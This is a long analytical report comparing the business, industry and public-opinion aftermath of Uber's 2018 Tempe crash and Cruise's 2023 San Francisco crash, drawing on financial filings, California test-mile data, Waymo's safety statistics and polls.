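Uber was already under pressure to cut its losses before the pandemic. When it reported a net loss of $8.5 billion for 2019, more than half of it from share-based pay, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that "the era of growth at all costs is over." The self-driving unit was an obvious place to save because it was losing about $130 million a quarter, more than any other Uber business except food delivery, according to Fortune's *Uber still isn't a business built to last* (2020). The quarterly loss had been $105 million a year earlier.

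The pandemic then hurt Uber's ride business, which funded everything else. In the last quarter of 2020, customers booked $6.8 billion of rides, half as much as a year earlier, and the adjusted profit from rides fell from $742 million to $293 million, according to Uber. By then the company had cut the self-driving unit's quarterly loss to $72 million. Associated Press (2020) linked the unit's sale to the revenue Uber had lost in the pandemic.

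Khosrowshahi presented the sale as part of a wider reorganization. According to Uber's *Q4 2020 Earnings Call* (2021), the company made 17 acquisitions and sales in 2020 to concentrate on rides and delivery. The sales and other savings removed more than $1 billion a year from its losses.

Those other sales included Jump, Uber's electric bicycle and scooter business, which it sold in the spring of 2020. They also included Elevate, its flying-taxi project, in a deal that closed in January 2021, the same month as the sale of the self-driving unit. Elevate was more like the self-driving unit, because it was also a long-term technology project outside Uber's main business. The Tempe crash can't explain either sale, so Uber would probably have wanted to stop paying for self-driving in 2020 even without the crash.

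It might have made an exception for a program that was close to carrying passengers without a driver, but Uber's was not, and its technical problems predated the crash. The Robot Report cites an account in The Information, a technology publication, that Uber's cars could not drive more than half a mile without a problem. It also quotes an email, written shortly before the crash, in which an employee complained that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February." That is a much higher rate than the NTSB's count of 37 crashes and other incidents over about 18 months, perhaps because the employee included minor damage or cars that people were driving.

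The crash could have made those problems harder to solve by reducing Uber's test driving. But even before the crash, Waymo's reported distance between interventions was more than 400 times Uber's. The two companies were driving in different places and may have counted interventions differently, but nine more months of testing would probably not have closed the gap.

Uber could have funded its self-driving unit for several more years, but it decided that rides and food delivery were a better use of the money. It ended 2020 with $6.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the last quarter of that year, it borrowed $1.15 billion at 0% interest by selling bonds that investors could convert into shares.

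### What the Aurora deal was worth

Uber exchanged its self-driving unit for a stake in Aurora and received no cash. Under the agreement in Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), Aurora took over the unit through a series of mergers and Uber invested $400 million in Aurora. In return, Uber expected to own about 26% of the combined company. Uber, the unit's other investors and the employees who moved to Aurora would together own about 40%.

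Those terms give a rough price for the unit. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) cites unnamed people who said the deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. A 40% share would have been worth $4 billion, or $3.6 billion after subtracting Uber's $400 million, which is about half the unit's valuation in mid-2019. The comparison is loose because no public market set either price and some of the employees' shares may have been an incentive to stay.

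Investors already knew about the crash in 2019, so it can't easily explain why Uber's self-driving unit later lost half its value. The NTSB's final report came out during that period and was embarrassing for Uber, but most of the safety failings it described dated from before the crash. The pandemic and the slow progress of the technology are more likely explanations.

Uber invested $400 million in Aurora when it sold Aurora its self-driving unit, and it received a 26% stake worth $2.6 billion at the reported valuation. Describing the $400 million as a payment to take the unit away would therefore be misleading. Uber later booked a $1.6 billion gain on the sale, but the gain was on paper because Uber had received shares in a private company.

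Uber's own program ended permanently, but many of its engineers and the technology they had built stayed in the industry under the program's new owner, Aurora. The unit's 1,200 employees were to join Aurora, which would triple its workforce, according to Smart Cities Dive (2020). Chapman and Hull described the result as a larger competitor to Waymo.

### What Cruise cost GM

Cruise cost far more than Uber's program. GM (2024) reported an operating loss at Cruise of $3.24 billion for 2022 and $3.48 billion for 2023. The loss grew by only 7% in the year of the crash, and nearly all of it would have occurred without the crash. The penalties for Cruise's false and incomplete reports were very small compared with the loss.

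The size of the loss depends on the measure. GM also gave a figure of $2.7 billion for 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive, which presumably leaves out some costs. Cruise's operations used $1.9 billion in cash, or about $160 million a month, slightly more than its monthly rate up to late October.

Cruise had almost no income to offset this. Its revenue was $102 million in both years, and GM subtracted a similar amount from its total revenue as internal transactions, so passengers' fares probably contributed very little. The suspension took away a business that Cruise hoped to build but that did not cover its expenses.

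Cruise was far from covering its costs. If each robotaxi had earned $100 a day more than it cost to operate, the company would have needed about 55,000 of them to cover $2 billion a year in other spending. Cruise had about 600 driverless cars before the 2023 crash, and Waymo's fleet had reached only about 4,000 by October 2026. An owner would have needed to keep funding Cruise for many years, with or without a suspension.

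Cruise depended on GM's willingness to keep funding it. Its cash and securities fell from $2.9 billion to $1.3 billion during 2023, and the remainder would have lasted about eight months at that year's rate of spending. GM could afford to provide more. GM (2024) told shareholders in a January letter that it was returning to them almost two-thirds of the $22 billion in free cash flow that its car business had generated in 2022 and 2023. The amount returned was more than GM spent on Cruise in total.

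### From the crash to GM's exit

Soon after its suspension, Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its employees and lost several key executives, Smart Cities Dive reported. In January 2024, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told investors that GM remained committed to Cruise and that the "foundational technology is sound." GM planned to spend less on Cruise that year and to expand more slowly.

GM was still paying for Cruise's robotaxi program in mid-2024, and in August Cruise announced a plan to offer its cars through Uber's app. If GM had decided right after the 2023 crash to close the robotaxi business, it would have had little reason to spend so much on it for another year.

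On December 10, 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and resources needed to expand the service. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year after restructuring Cruise. In *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*, Panday (2024) quotes the chief financial officer, Paul Jacobson, as telling investors on a call that day that the savings would cut annual spending of about $2 billion by more than half and that GM had already invested $10 billion.

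The crash is not among these reasons, but it had made each problem worse. Cruise needed more time because it had not yet resumed its paid driverless service. It needed more money because GM kept paying for engineers and buildings in the meantime. At $2 billion a year, the 14 months between the crash and the exit would have cost about $2.3 billion, nearly a quarter of everything GM had invested. Competition had grown stronger partly because Waymo could expand in San Francisco while Cruise could not.

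Jacobson also told investors that GM had been assessing its self-driving strategy "over the past year" and had talked to potential investors, but had found no option that served its shareholders. If he meant exactly a year, the assessment began in about December 2023, two months after the crash. This timing is the best evidence in GM's own statements that the crash prompted the assessment. It is not conclusive, because GM might well have reviewed a project losing over $3 billion a year around then anyway.

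Uber's unit raised outside money in the year after its crash, while Cruise did not find any that GM would accept. Investors or GM may have seen Cruise as damaged by its crash, but there were also reasons unrelated to the crash. Cruise needed several times as much money each year, interest rates were much higher in 2024 than in 2019, and by 2024 Cruise was clearly behind Waymo.

| | Uber | Cruise |
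|---|---|---|
| Loss in the year before the crash | $543 million (2017) | $3.24 billion (2022) |
| Loss in the year of the crash | $537 million (2018) | $3.48 billion (2023) |
| Outside investment after the crash | $1 billion in 2019 | Talks, but no deal |
| Time from crash to announced exit | 33 months | 14 months |
| Reasons the owner gave | Focus on rides and delivery | Time, cost and competition |
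| What happened to the technology | Merged into Aurora | Moved to GM's work on private cars |

The two companies calculated their losses differently, so the table is a better guide to how each one's loss changed than to the exact gap between them.

### Closures without a comparable crash

Many smaller programs disappeared over the same period, though regulators had suspended almost none of them. The number of California testing permit holders fell from 62 in January 2019 to 36 in June 2026, a net loss of about 7% a year.

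If Uber and Cruise had faced only this ordinary risk, Uber would have had roughly an 18% chance of leaving within 33 months of its crash, and Cruise about an 8% chance within 14 months. The true rate of departures must have been higher, since new companies replaced some of those that left. Doubling the estimated rate raises the chances to 33% for Uber and 16% for Cruise. By this measure, Uber's exit would not have been surprising without a crash, and Cruise's would have been a little more surprising.

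The estimate is crude because most permit holders were probably much smaller than Uber or Cruise. A large program may be less likely to close because its owner is rich, or more likely to close because it costs so much. A company can also give up a California permit and keep operating elsewhere. These two crashes get so much attention partly because both companies closed their programs. Pony.ai, the only other company the DMV had acted against by June 2026, went on to build a fleet of more than 1,700 cars.

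Uber and GM both left the field after years of losses, with no reliable date for a profit. These problems came from the difficulty of the technology as well as the cost, because a system that worked sooner would have started earning sooner. High interest rates may have mattered to GM, since they make distant profits worth less today, but they do not explain both exits, because Uber left when it could borrow at 0%.

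GM and Uber were also cutting back businesses unconnected to the crashes. In the weeks before it left the robotaxi business, GM agreed to sell its share of a battery plant in Lansing, Michigan, and reported progress in restructuring its loss-making operations in China. Jacobson told investors that the Cruise decision followed the same principle. The two companies' other cuts suggest that financial discipline was more than an excuse for an embarrassing retreat.

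Share prices help little in separating these causes. An event study compares a company's share price with the wider market in the days around an event, but no sound one isolates the effect of either crash. Such a study is impossible for Uber because its shares did not begin trading until May 2019. For Cruise, it would have to use the shares of GM, which had $171.8 billion in revenue in 2023 and whose share price depended mostly on selling ordinary cars.

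### What Uber and GM did next

Neither company abandoned automated driving. Uber's agreement with Aurora included a plan to offer self-driving cars on Uber's ride-hailing network, and Uber has since taken the same approach with other developers. By 2026 it had committed more than $10 billion to other companies' robotaxis, over three times the nearly $3 billion it had reportedly spent developing its own, although the larger figure measures commitments rather than spending. Uber evidently still expected robotaxis to matter to its business but wanted other companies to develop them.

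This arrangement also lets Uber send customers to another developer's cars or to human drivers if one developer loses its permits after a crash. In 2018, Uber had only its own self-driving program, and all of its cars came off the road after the crash.

GM, by contrast, kept the technology and dropped the taxi service. It combined Cruise's engineers with its own to work on cars for private owners, building on Super Cruise, its hands-free driver-assistance system. At the time of the exit, GM offered Super Cruise on more than 20 models, and drivers were using it for over 10 million miles a month. GM next plans a system that lets drivers look away until the car signals them to take over, and it eventually aims to build a private car that needs no human driver.

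Under the new plan, GM can earn money from each improvement as it sells cars, without first building a fleet and a taxi business. GM also doesn't need to win back the permits that Cruise lost, at least while a human remains responsible for the driving. GM did not give this as a reason, but it must have been part of the attraction after 13 months without a full return to service in California.

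## Miles, vehicles and rides of the companies that kept expanding

The two crashes do not appear to have slowed the whole industry. In California, the companies still on the road drove far more in the year of the Tempe crash. Test driving there fell by half in the year after the San Francisco crash, but Cruise's absence probably explains much of that decline, and Waymo's driverless service was growing quickly at the time.

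### California test miles after the Tempe crash

Companies that test in California must tell the DMV how many miles their cars drove autonomously on the state's public roads in the 12 months to the end of November. The Tempe crash came about three and a half months into the 2018 reporting year.

| Year to November | All companies | Waymo | Cruise | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 500,000 | 352,545 | 127,516 | About 20,000 |
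| 2018 | 2.05 million | 1,271,587 | 447,621 | About 330,000 |
| 2019 | 2.88 million | 1,454,137 | 831,040 | About 590,000 |
| 2020 | 1.99 million | 628,839 | 770,049 | About 590,000 |

The totals come from California DMV (2019), California DMV (2020) and, for 2020, a DMV announcement that eDriving reproduced. The company figures come from The Robot Report and Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The last column is the total minus the company figures, and is very rough for 2017 because the DMV rounded that year's total.

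Test driving quadrupled in 2018, the year of the Uber crash, and grew by another 40% in 2019. The growth extended beyond the two leaders. Zoox, a robotaxi developer that Amazon later bought, more than doubled its miles between 2018 and 2019, from 30,764 to 67,015.

Uber's departure barely affected the California total. Uber drove 26,899 miles there before it stopped, about 1.3% of the 2018 figure, according to The Robot Report. But it did most of its driving in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which did not require mileage reports, so the table leaves out most of the test miles lost when Uber stopped.

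A company's mileage in California can also fall while the company is growing. Harris reports in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo drove 635,868 miles in the state in 2016, over 95% of the total. The next year it drove just over half as many miles there because it had moved much of its driving to Phoenix, but its national mileage doubled to nearly 2 million.

Waymo's national mileage milestones are more closely spaced than annual totals, which could hide a pause of a few weeks. Waymo passed 5 million miles in February 2018, having driven the latest million in just under three months, or about 11,000 miles a day (Waymo, 2018). By July 20 it had reached 8 million and was driving 25,000 miles a day (Segarra, 2018). Waymo therefore roughly doubled its daily driving over a five-month period that included Herzberg's death.

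Waymo's daily mileage then leveled off. The company announced 10 million miles on October 10, 2018, in *Where the next 10 million miles will take us*, and had passed 20 million by early January 2020 (Pressman, 2020, *Waymo Reaches 20 Million Miles of Autonomous Driving*). That is about 22,000 miles a day over 15 months, slightly less than in July 2018. The Uber crash probably didn't cause the leveling off, since Waymo was increasing its daily mileage in the spring of 2018, when a reaction to the crash would have been most likely.

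Between 2018 and 2020, test driving in California fell only in 2020, when many companies shut down for part of the year during the pandemic. Waymo's miles in the state dropped by 57% that year and Cruise's by 7%, so the 2020 figures can't be used to judge the effects of the Tempe crash. In 2021 the state total rose to about 4 million miles, more than 2.3 million of them Waymo's, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles.

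### Waymo's orders and its first paid service

Nine days after the Tempe crash, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced a partnership to build self-driving electric cars for Waymo. It expected to supply up to 20,000 in the first two years of production. *Waymo Has Ordered Way Mo' Self-Driving Chrysler Minivans* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Waymo expanded its partnership with Fiat Chrysler on May 31 by ordering up to 62,000 minivans. Fiat Chrysler had delivered only 600 by then.

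The Fiat Chrysler minivan order is better evidence of confidence than the Jaguar announcement. Waymo and Jaguar must have been negotiating before the crash, so their announcement mainly shows that neither backed out. The minivan order came ten weeks after the crash, by which time Arizona had suspended Uber and Uber had decided to leave the state.

Both orders were poor forecasts of Waymo's fleet size. Together they allowed for 82,000 vehicles, about 20 times as many as Waymo had in October 2026. Waymo committed to very little by ordering "up to" a given number, and an order of that size was also good publicity.

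On December 5, 2018, Waymo launched its commercial service, Waymo One, for hundreds of people in the Phoenix area who had already been riding in its cars. Waymo (2018) said that trained drivers would supervise the cars at first, although it had already given some riders driverless trips. Waymo was therefore willing to start charging within nine months of the Uber crash, but the launch does not show that it was ready to charge for rides without a safety driver.

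Waymo was also slow to use its new permit in California. It reported no driverless test miles on the state's public roads from December 2018 to November 2019, according to The Robot Report. Waymo said it used California mainly for engineering work and did most of its large-scale driving in Phoenix.

### Test miles after the San Francisco crash

Companies drove a record 9.07 million test miles in California in the year to November 2023, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024). Cruise's suspension began five weeks before that year ended. The total fell to 4.50 million the next year, according to the department's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Testing with safety drivers fell by 32%, and driverless testing fell by 83%, from 3.27 million miles to 553,000.

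The drop of 4.6 million test miles in the state is the strongest sign in the operating data of an industry-wide slowdown, but some of it comes from Cruise's absence. Cruise drove 39% of the state's test miles in 2020. If its share in 2023 was 30%, losing all of its miles would account for 2.7 million of the drop.

The reports also leave out driving under deployment permits, as the DMV noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). When a company moves its cars from testing to paid service, their miles no longer count toward the total. Waymo had just received permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, so at least part of the drop could reflect its progress from testing to paid service.

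Nine companies stopped testing and withdrew from California's program in the year after the Cruise crash, compared with four the year before. The number with permits to test with a safety driver fell from 38 to 31. Some may have left because Cruise's troubles frightened their investors, but small developers had been leaving for years. By the year to November 2025, test driving was back above 9 million miles.

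### Waymo's growth since 2023

Waymo publishes its mileage and ride figures when it chooses to, so the series below has gaps. Its California ride figures are more regular because it must report them to the CPUC.

| Date | Rides per week | Driverless miles to date | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | – | 1 million | – |
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – | – |
| October 2023, Cruise only | – | – | About 600, of which 400 in San Francisco |
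| December 2023 | – | 7.1 million | – |
| September 2024 | – | 22.2 million | About 300 each in San Francisco and Phoenix |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | – | – |
| September 2025 | About 238,000 in California | 127 million | – |
| March 2026 | – | 220 million | – |
| June 2026 | 315,000 in California | 270 million | – |
| September 2026 | 357,000 in California | – | At least 3,800 |
| October 2026 | – | – | About 4,000 |
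| November 2026 | Over 500,000 | – | – |

The Cruise crash did not visibly interrupt Waymo's growth. According to The Verge Today, Waymo's driverless mileage tripled between its December 2023 safety data release and the next one about eight months later. Based on figures in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, doubling about every five months on average. These figures are too far apart to show a pause of a few weeks after the crash.

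Growth has since slowed. The next doubling, from 250,000 rides a week to the half million that Sataua reported, took up to 19 months. In the five metropolitan areas that its safety data covers, Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in each of the first two quarters of 2026, so its quarterly mileage there was no longer growing. The slowdown came too long after the Cruise crash to be a direct effect of it, and a fleet of thousands is harder to double than a fleet of hundreds.

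Waymo grew much faster in California, the state that had suspended Cruise, than in Phoenix. The table compares June 2024 figures from The Verge Today with figures Waymo published for March 2026.

| Area | Driverless miles through June 2024 | Driverless miles through March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 15.4 million | 80.6 million |
| San Francisco (Bay Area in 2026) | 5.9 million | 67.1 million |
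| Los Angeles | 855,000 | 51.8 million |
| Austin | 14,000 | 15.8 million |
| Atlanta | – | 5.4 million |

California may now provide as much as 70% of Waymo's rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million rides in the state in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. The weekly average had fallen from 315,000 in June to about 288,000 in July and August, when Waymo's cars were off the freeways or only starting to return to them.

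The same data show why miles are a poor measure of progress. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in California than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. They had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. Hubbard suggests Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, or that some cars were preparing for new areas. Waymo wrote in *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) that its mileage was "not a meaningful measure of progress, without context."

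### Why sources count 13, 14 or 15 cities

After Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on September 1, 2026, sources disagreed about how many cities it served. Compton counted 14. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, lists 14 as well, with the San Francisco Bay Area as one entry, and says the count is 15 if San Jose is separate. He also writes that Waymo serves 13 metropolitan areas, but he does not say which of the 14 he left out, so this may be a mistake.

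Waymo's fleet size varies widely by market. It had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in each of San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. A market's opening date also depends on what counts as open. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo began carrying people from a waiting list in February 2026 but did not open to everyone until August.

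Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month across all cities is almost certainly too high, since half a million rides a week is about 2.2 million a month. He assumed that cars elsewhere were as busy as those in the Bay Area.

### Who replaced Cruise in San Francisco

Waymo did not immediately replace Cruise's cars in San Francisco, though it was the obvious company to take over Cruise's customers. Waymo had about 300 cars in the city in September 2024, while Cruise had had about 400 there before its suspension. If all 400 were running, the city had fewer robotaxis almost a year after the crash than Cruise alone had operated. If the August 2023 cut left only 200 of them on the street, the city's total still fell if Waymo had more than 100 cars there at the time.

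By September 2026 Waymo's Bay Area fleet was three times the size of Cruise's old San Francisco fleet, but it covered a much larger area. It is unclear how many of Waymo's new passengers had once used Cruise. Some of Cruise's customers presumably went back to Uber, Lyft or the bus, at least until Waymo had more cars.

### Baidu, Zoox and Tesla

Baidu's Apollo Go is the closest to Waymo in published mileage. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Baidu reported more than 240 million kilometers (about 150 million miles) of fully driverless travel, according to FintecDaily. That was more than half of Waymo's total at the time and about two-thirds of the distance Apollo Go's cars had driven autonomously. The other third must have been driven with a safety driver on board.

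Baidu said it was present in 28 cities worldwide, twice Waymo's 14, but a company can be present in a city without offering driverless rides there. Baidu began testing cars in London in July 2026 with safety operators on board, and the public will not be able to ride in them until 2027, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). By September, Baidu had only partly reopened in Wuhan, which had been its largest driverless market.

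Zoox is much smaller. It drove 102,521 test miles in California in 2020, more than in 2019 despite the pandemic, and has since opened a service in Las Vegas. It uses a boxy vehicle of its own design that has no driver's seat, so its service is driverless, like Waymo's.

The size of Tesla's service, and how much of it is driverless, are harder to determine. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas in five markets, about as much as Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla's Houston area was therefore about five times the size of Waymo's there. But a company can serve a large area with few cars, and whether an employee rides along cannot be determined from its size. Tesla reported only 12 automated test miles in California in 2019 and none in 2020, but its main product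 then was driver assistance, which the state does not count.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars had completed more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. In an analysis of those miles published on September 24, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

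Waymo calculates how often human drivers crash per mile in the areas where its cars operate, multiplies that rate by its own mileage, and compares the result with the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault. It calculated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. That is roughly 0.7 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers.

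Some cities have much higher crash rates than others, so comparing Waymo's cars with a national average could make them look safer or less safe than they are. In a late 2025 version of the data, human drivers in San Francisco had 0.39 serious-injury crashes per million miles, almost four times the rate in Phoenix (Waymo).

The empty miles could account for some of the reduction in injury crashes, because a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt, while a Waymo car often has nobody. They can't explain the figure for pedestrians, who are outside the car. Waymo's June 2026 analysis also reported 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone being hurt (Waymo, 2026). The empty miles are a stronger reason to doubt Waymo's claim that at least 841 people avoided injury, because human drivers might never have driven many of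 those miles.

Outsiders have checked Waymo's safety results, but mostly with the company's own data. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, analyzed nearly 100 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious ones than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025). Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which limits how much it could leave out, but it chooses the human benchmark and how to present the comparison.

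Bryan Reimer's objection that the software keeps changing is the most serious one, but the data weaken it somewhat. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives Waymo's total as of September 2025, which means its cars drove more than half of the 270 million miles in the following nine months. The reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% as the mileage has grown. But a software update can still introduce a new fault, however many miles the old version has driven. Waymo was also starting to test a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in the summer of 2026.

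California's collision data are consistent with Waymo's. Waymo's cars had 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published comparable figures. The CPUC counts any contact, however minor, so this rate cannot be compared with Waymo's figures for injury crashes.

### How a safety record can protect a rival's permits

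A good safety record can help a company keep its permits after a rival's crash, because it gives officials grounds for treating the crash as the rival's problem. But the record has to cover many miles to be useful. At the human rate implied by Waymo's 2026 data, a company with 500,000 driverless miles would expect only about two injury crashes, so it could have none by luck. The data Waymo released two months after Cruise's suspension covered 7.1 million miles, in which about 27 injury crashes would be expected at the human rate. Waymo's reported reduction of 85% would leave about four, a difference too large to be due to chance.

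The same data covered far too few miles to compare rates of serious injury, the kind of harm that had just led to Cruise losing its permits. Human drivers would have had only one or two serious-injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, based on the average human rate of 0.21 per million miles in Waymo's late 2025 data. In 2023, Waymo could therefore argue that its cars injured people less often, but not yet that they caused fewer serious injuries.

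## Public opinion before and after the crashes

Trust in self-driving cars fell after the Tempe crash, and at least some of it came back within weeks. Two national polls taken before and after the San Francisco crash show no similar fall, and support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose over the next two years. Most Americans were wary before either crash. In May 2017, 56% told the Pew Research Center that they would not want to ride in a driverless vehicle, and 87% favored requiring a person in the driver's seat who could take over in an emergency.

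### A survey that was already running in March 2018

Researchers opened an online survey of US adults about two weeks before the Tempe crash and kept it running until April 30, 2018. This allows a better comparison than the usual method, in which pollsters start asking questions after a crash and compare the answers with an older poll. Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Vehicle Failure*, analyzed the answers of 1,409 people.

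The survey measured four attitudes toward automated vehicles: general impression, trust, acceptance and perceived safety. All four fell significantly after the crash, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the drops, though they could still have been small. Three returned to their earlier levels after about a month, but perceived safety had still not recovered when the survey closed six weeks after Herzberg's death.

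Different people answered before and after the crash, so the comparison could mislead if, for example, the later group was older, since older respondents were more negative throughout. The researchers included age, gender, education, place of residence and usual means of transport in their analysis, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. People upset by the crash may have been more willing to fill in a survey about self-driving cars in late March than in late April. If so, both the fall and the recovery would look bigger than they were.

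### Tweets and polls from the same spring

Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, searched Twitter for five keywords in the 15 days before and after the March 2018 crashes and found over 1.7 million tweets. They used sentiment analysis software to classify the wording of each tweet as positive or negative. The share of tweets about self-driving technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%, while the share for tweets about Uber rose from 19% to 30%.

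At face value, the technology's reputation suffered more than Uber's. But many tweets about Uber must have been about ordinary rides, which would have diluted any reaction to the crash. There are also good reasons to distrust the 46%. Othman (2022), in *Public attitude towards autonomous vehicles before and after crashes*, points out that most of the tweets link to a news story, so it is hard to tell what the person posting thinks. A headline about a death can count as a negative opinion. Twitter's users were also richer, better educated and more often male than the general population.

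Othman surveyed the same 5,880 Americans twice in 2022, before and after telling them about nine crashes, to avoid comparing different people. Respondents became more negative about autonomous vehicles, especially if they were older, female or new to the subject. This is decent evidence that crashes can change opinions. But few people hear about nine crashes in a row, and Othman asked the second set of questions immediately afterward, when any effect would have been strongest.

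The polling company Morning Consult surveyed two national samples of about 2,200 adults, one in January 2018 and the other from March 29 to April 1. According to its *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018), the share who thought self-driving cars less safe than human drivers rose from 36% to 50%, while the share who thought them safer fell from 33% to 27%. On balance, more than half of the increase in doubters came from people who had previously given neither answer, rather than from those who had thought the cars safer.

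AAA, the motoring organization, was already asking US drivers before the 2018 Uber crash whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said they would, but by December the figure had fallen to 63%. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that it was 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after the crash. Among millennials, it rose from 49% to 64%. The April survey covered just over 1,000 adults, and with two samples of that size, sampling error could account for about four points of the overall ten-point rise.

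It is less clear that the crash explains the rest of the April rise in fear. AAA's figure had fallen 15 points during 2017, so it can change by more than that rise in a year without a crash like the one in Tempe. If the December reading was unusually low, part of the April rise was a return to normal.

In all of these studies, the effect of the Uber crash is also mixed with that of a second crash. On March 23, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, hit a highway median near Mountain View, California, killing the driver. Transport Topics' *Fear of Autonomous Vehicles Rises After High-Profile Roadway Deaths* attributes AAA's increase to both deaths. In Morning Consult's poll, 60% of people had heard at least some news of the Uber crash, compared with 40% for the Tesla crash, so the Uber crash probably had more influence. Amitai Bin-Nun,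 who worked for a group that supports self-driving cars, told Morning Consult that the public often "just lumped together" self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance.

Tapiro and colleagues' survey was open during the five days between the crashes, so in principle it could isolate the effect of the Uber crash. But if responses arrived at an even rate, only about 120 people responded in that time.

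### How long the loss of trust lasted

AAA's series and an index published by JD Power, a market research company, are the easiest ways to follow opinion over the years. For its index, JD Power asks vehicle owners online about seven topics, such as riding in, sharing the road with and buying a self-driving car, and turns the answers into a score out of 100. It surveyed 2,898 owners in 2026.

| Year | AAA: afraid to ride | JD Power: confidence index |
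|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | – |
| December 2017 | 63% | – |
| April 2018, after the Tempe crash | 73% | – |
| 2019 | 71% | – |
| 2021 | – | 42 |
| 2022 | 55% | 39 |
| 2023, before the San Francisco crash | 68% | 37 |
| 2024 | 66% | 39 |
| 2025 | 61% | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 |

*Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reports that AAA's next survey after April 2018 found 71% of people afraid. A drop of only two points in most of a year is hard to reconcile with a recovery in one month. The most likely explanation is that AAA asks about fear, which is closest to perceived safety, the one attitude that had not recovered by the end of the period Tapiro and colleagues studied. By 2022 only 55% were afraid, fewer than before the crash. The Tempe crash therefore affected this measure for months, but within four years the effect had worn off or other news had outweighed it.

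AAA also records how many drivers would trust a self-driving car and how many are unsure, and these answers make the recovery from fear look weaker. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, 20% of drivers said they would trust one and 7% were unsure. CarList's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* reports that in 2023 only 9% would trust one and about a quarter were unsure. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that the share who would trust one had risen to 13% by 2025, still below the 2018 level. The large increase in unsure answers suggests that AAA may have changed how it ran the survey, so the figures for 2018 and the 2020s may not be strictly comparable.

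### Opinion after the San Francisco crash

The big rise in fear in the 2020s came before the 2023 Cruise crash. AAA's measure of fear of self-driving cars rose 13 points between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Robotaxis may not have been the reason, since few Americans had seen one by then. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that 22% of Americans in the 2023 survey expected driver-assistance systems with names like Autopilot to drive a car without supervision. Some people who said they feared self-driving cars may therefore have had Teslas in mind.

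After the Cruise crash, the figure slipped to 66% and then to 61% in January 2025 (F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025)). JD Power released its *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2023) two days after the crash, so it must have surveyed people beforehand. The index was already down five points in two years, which JD Power partly blamed on media coverage of robotaxi failures. The index rose two points in the first reading after the crash (JD Power's *Mobility Confidence Index Study* (2024)) and was unchanged in April 2026 (JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026)).

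Neither series could show a fall that lasted only a few weeks, as most of those measured by Tapiro and colleagues in 2018 did. There seems to be no comparable survey for October 2023. The yearly figures do make it unlikely that a large loss of trust persisted into the following year.

AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that comfort with fully automated robotaxis and private cars declined over the period, while comfort with automated subways and trains increased. Each summer, the foundation surveyed a sample designed to represent the whole country and kept the answers of licensed drivers who knew at least a little about automation. Its sampling is better than that of an online survey of vehicle owners, so JD Power's flat trend may be a little too optimistic. But a six-year decline could have many causes,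 and the first of these surveys came more than a year after the Tempe crash.

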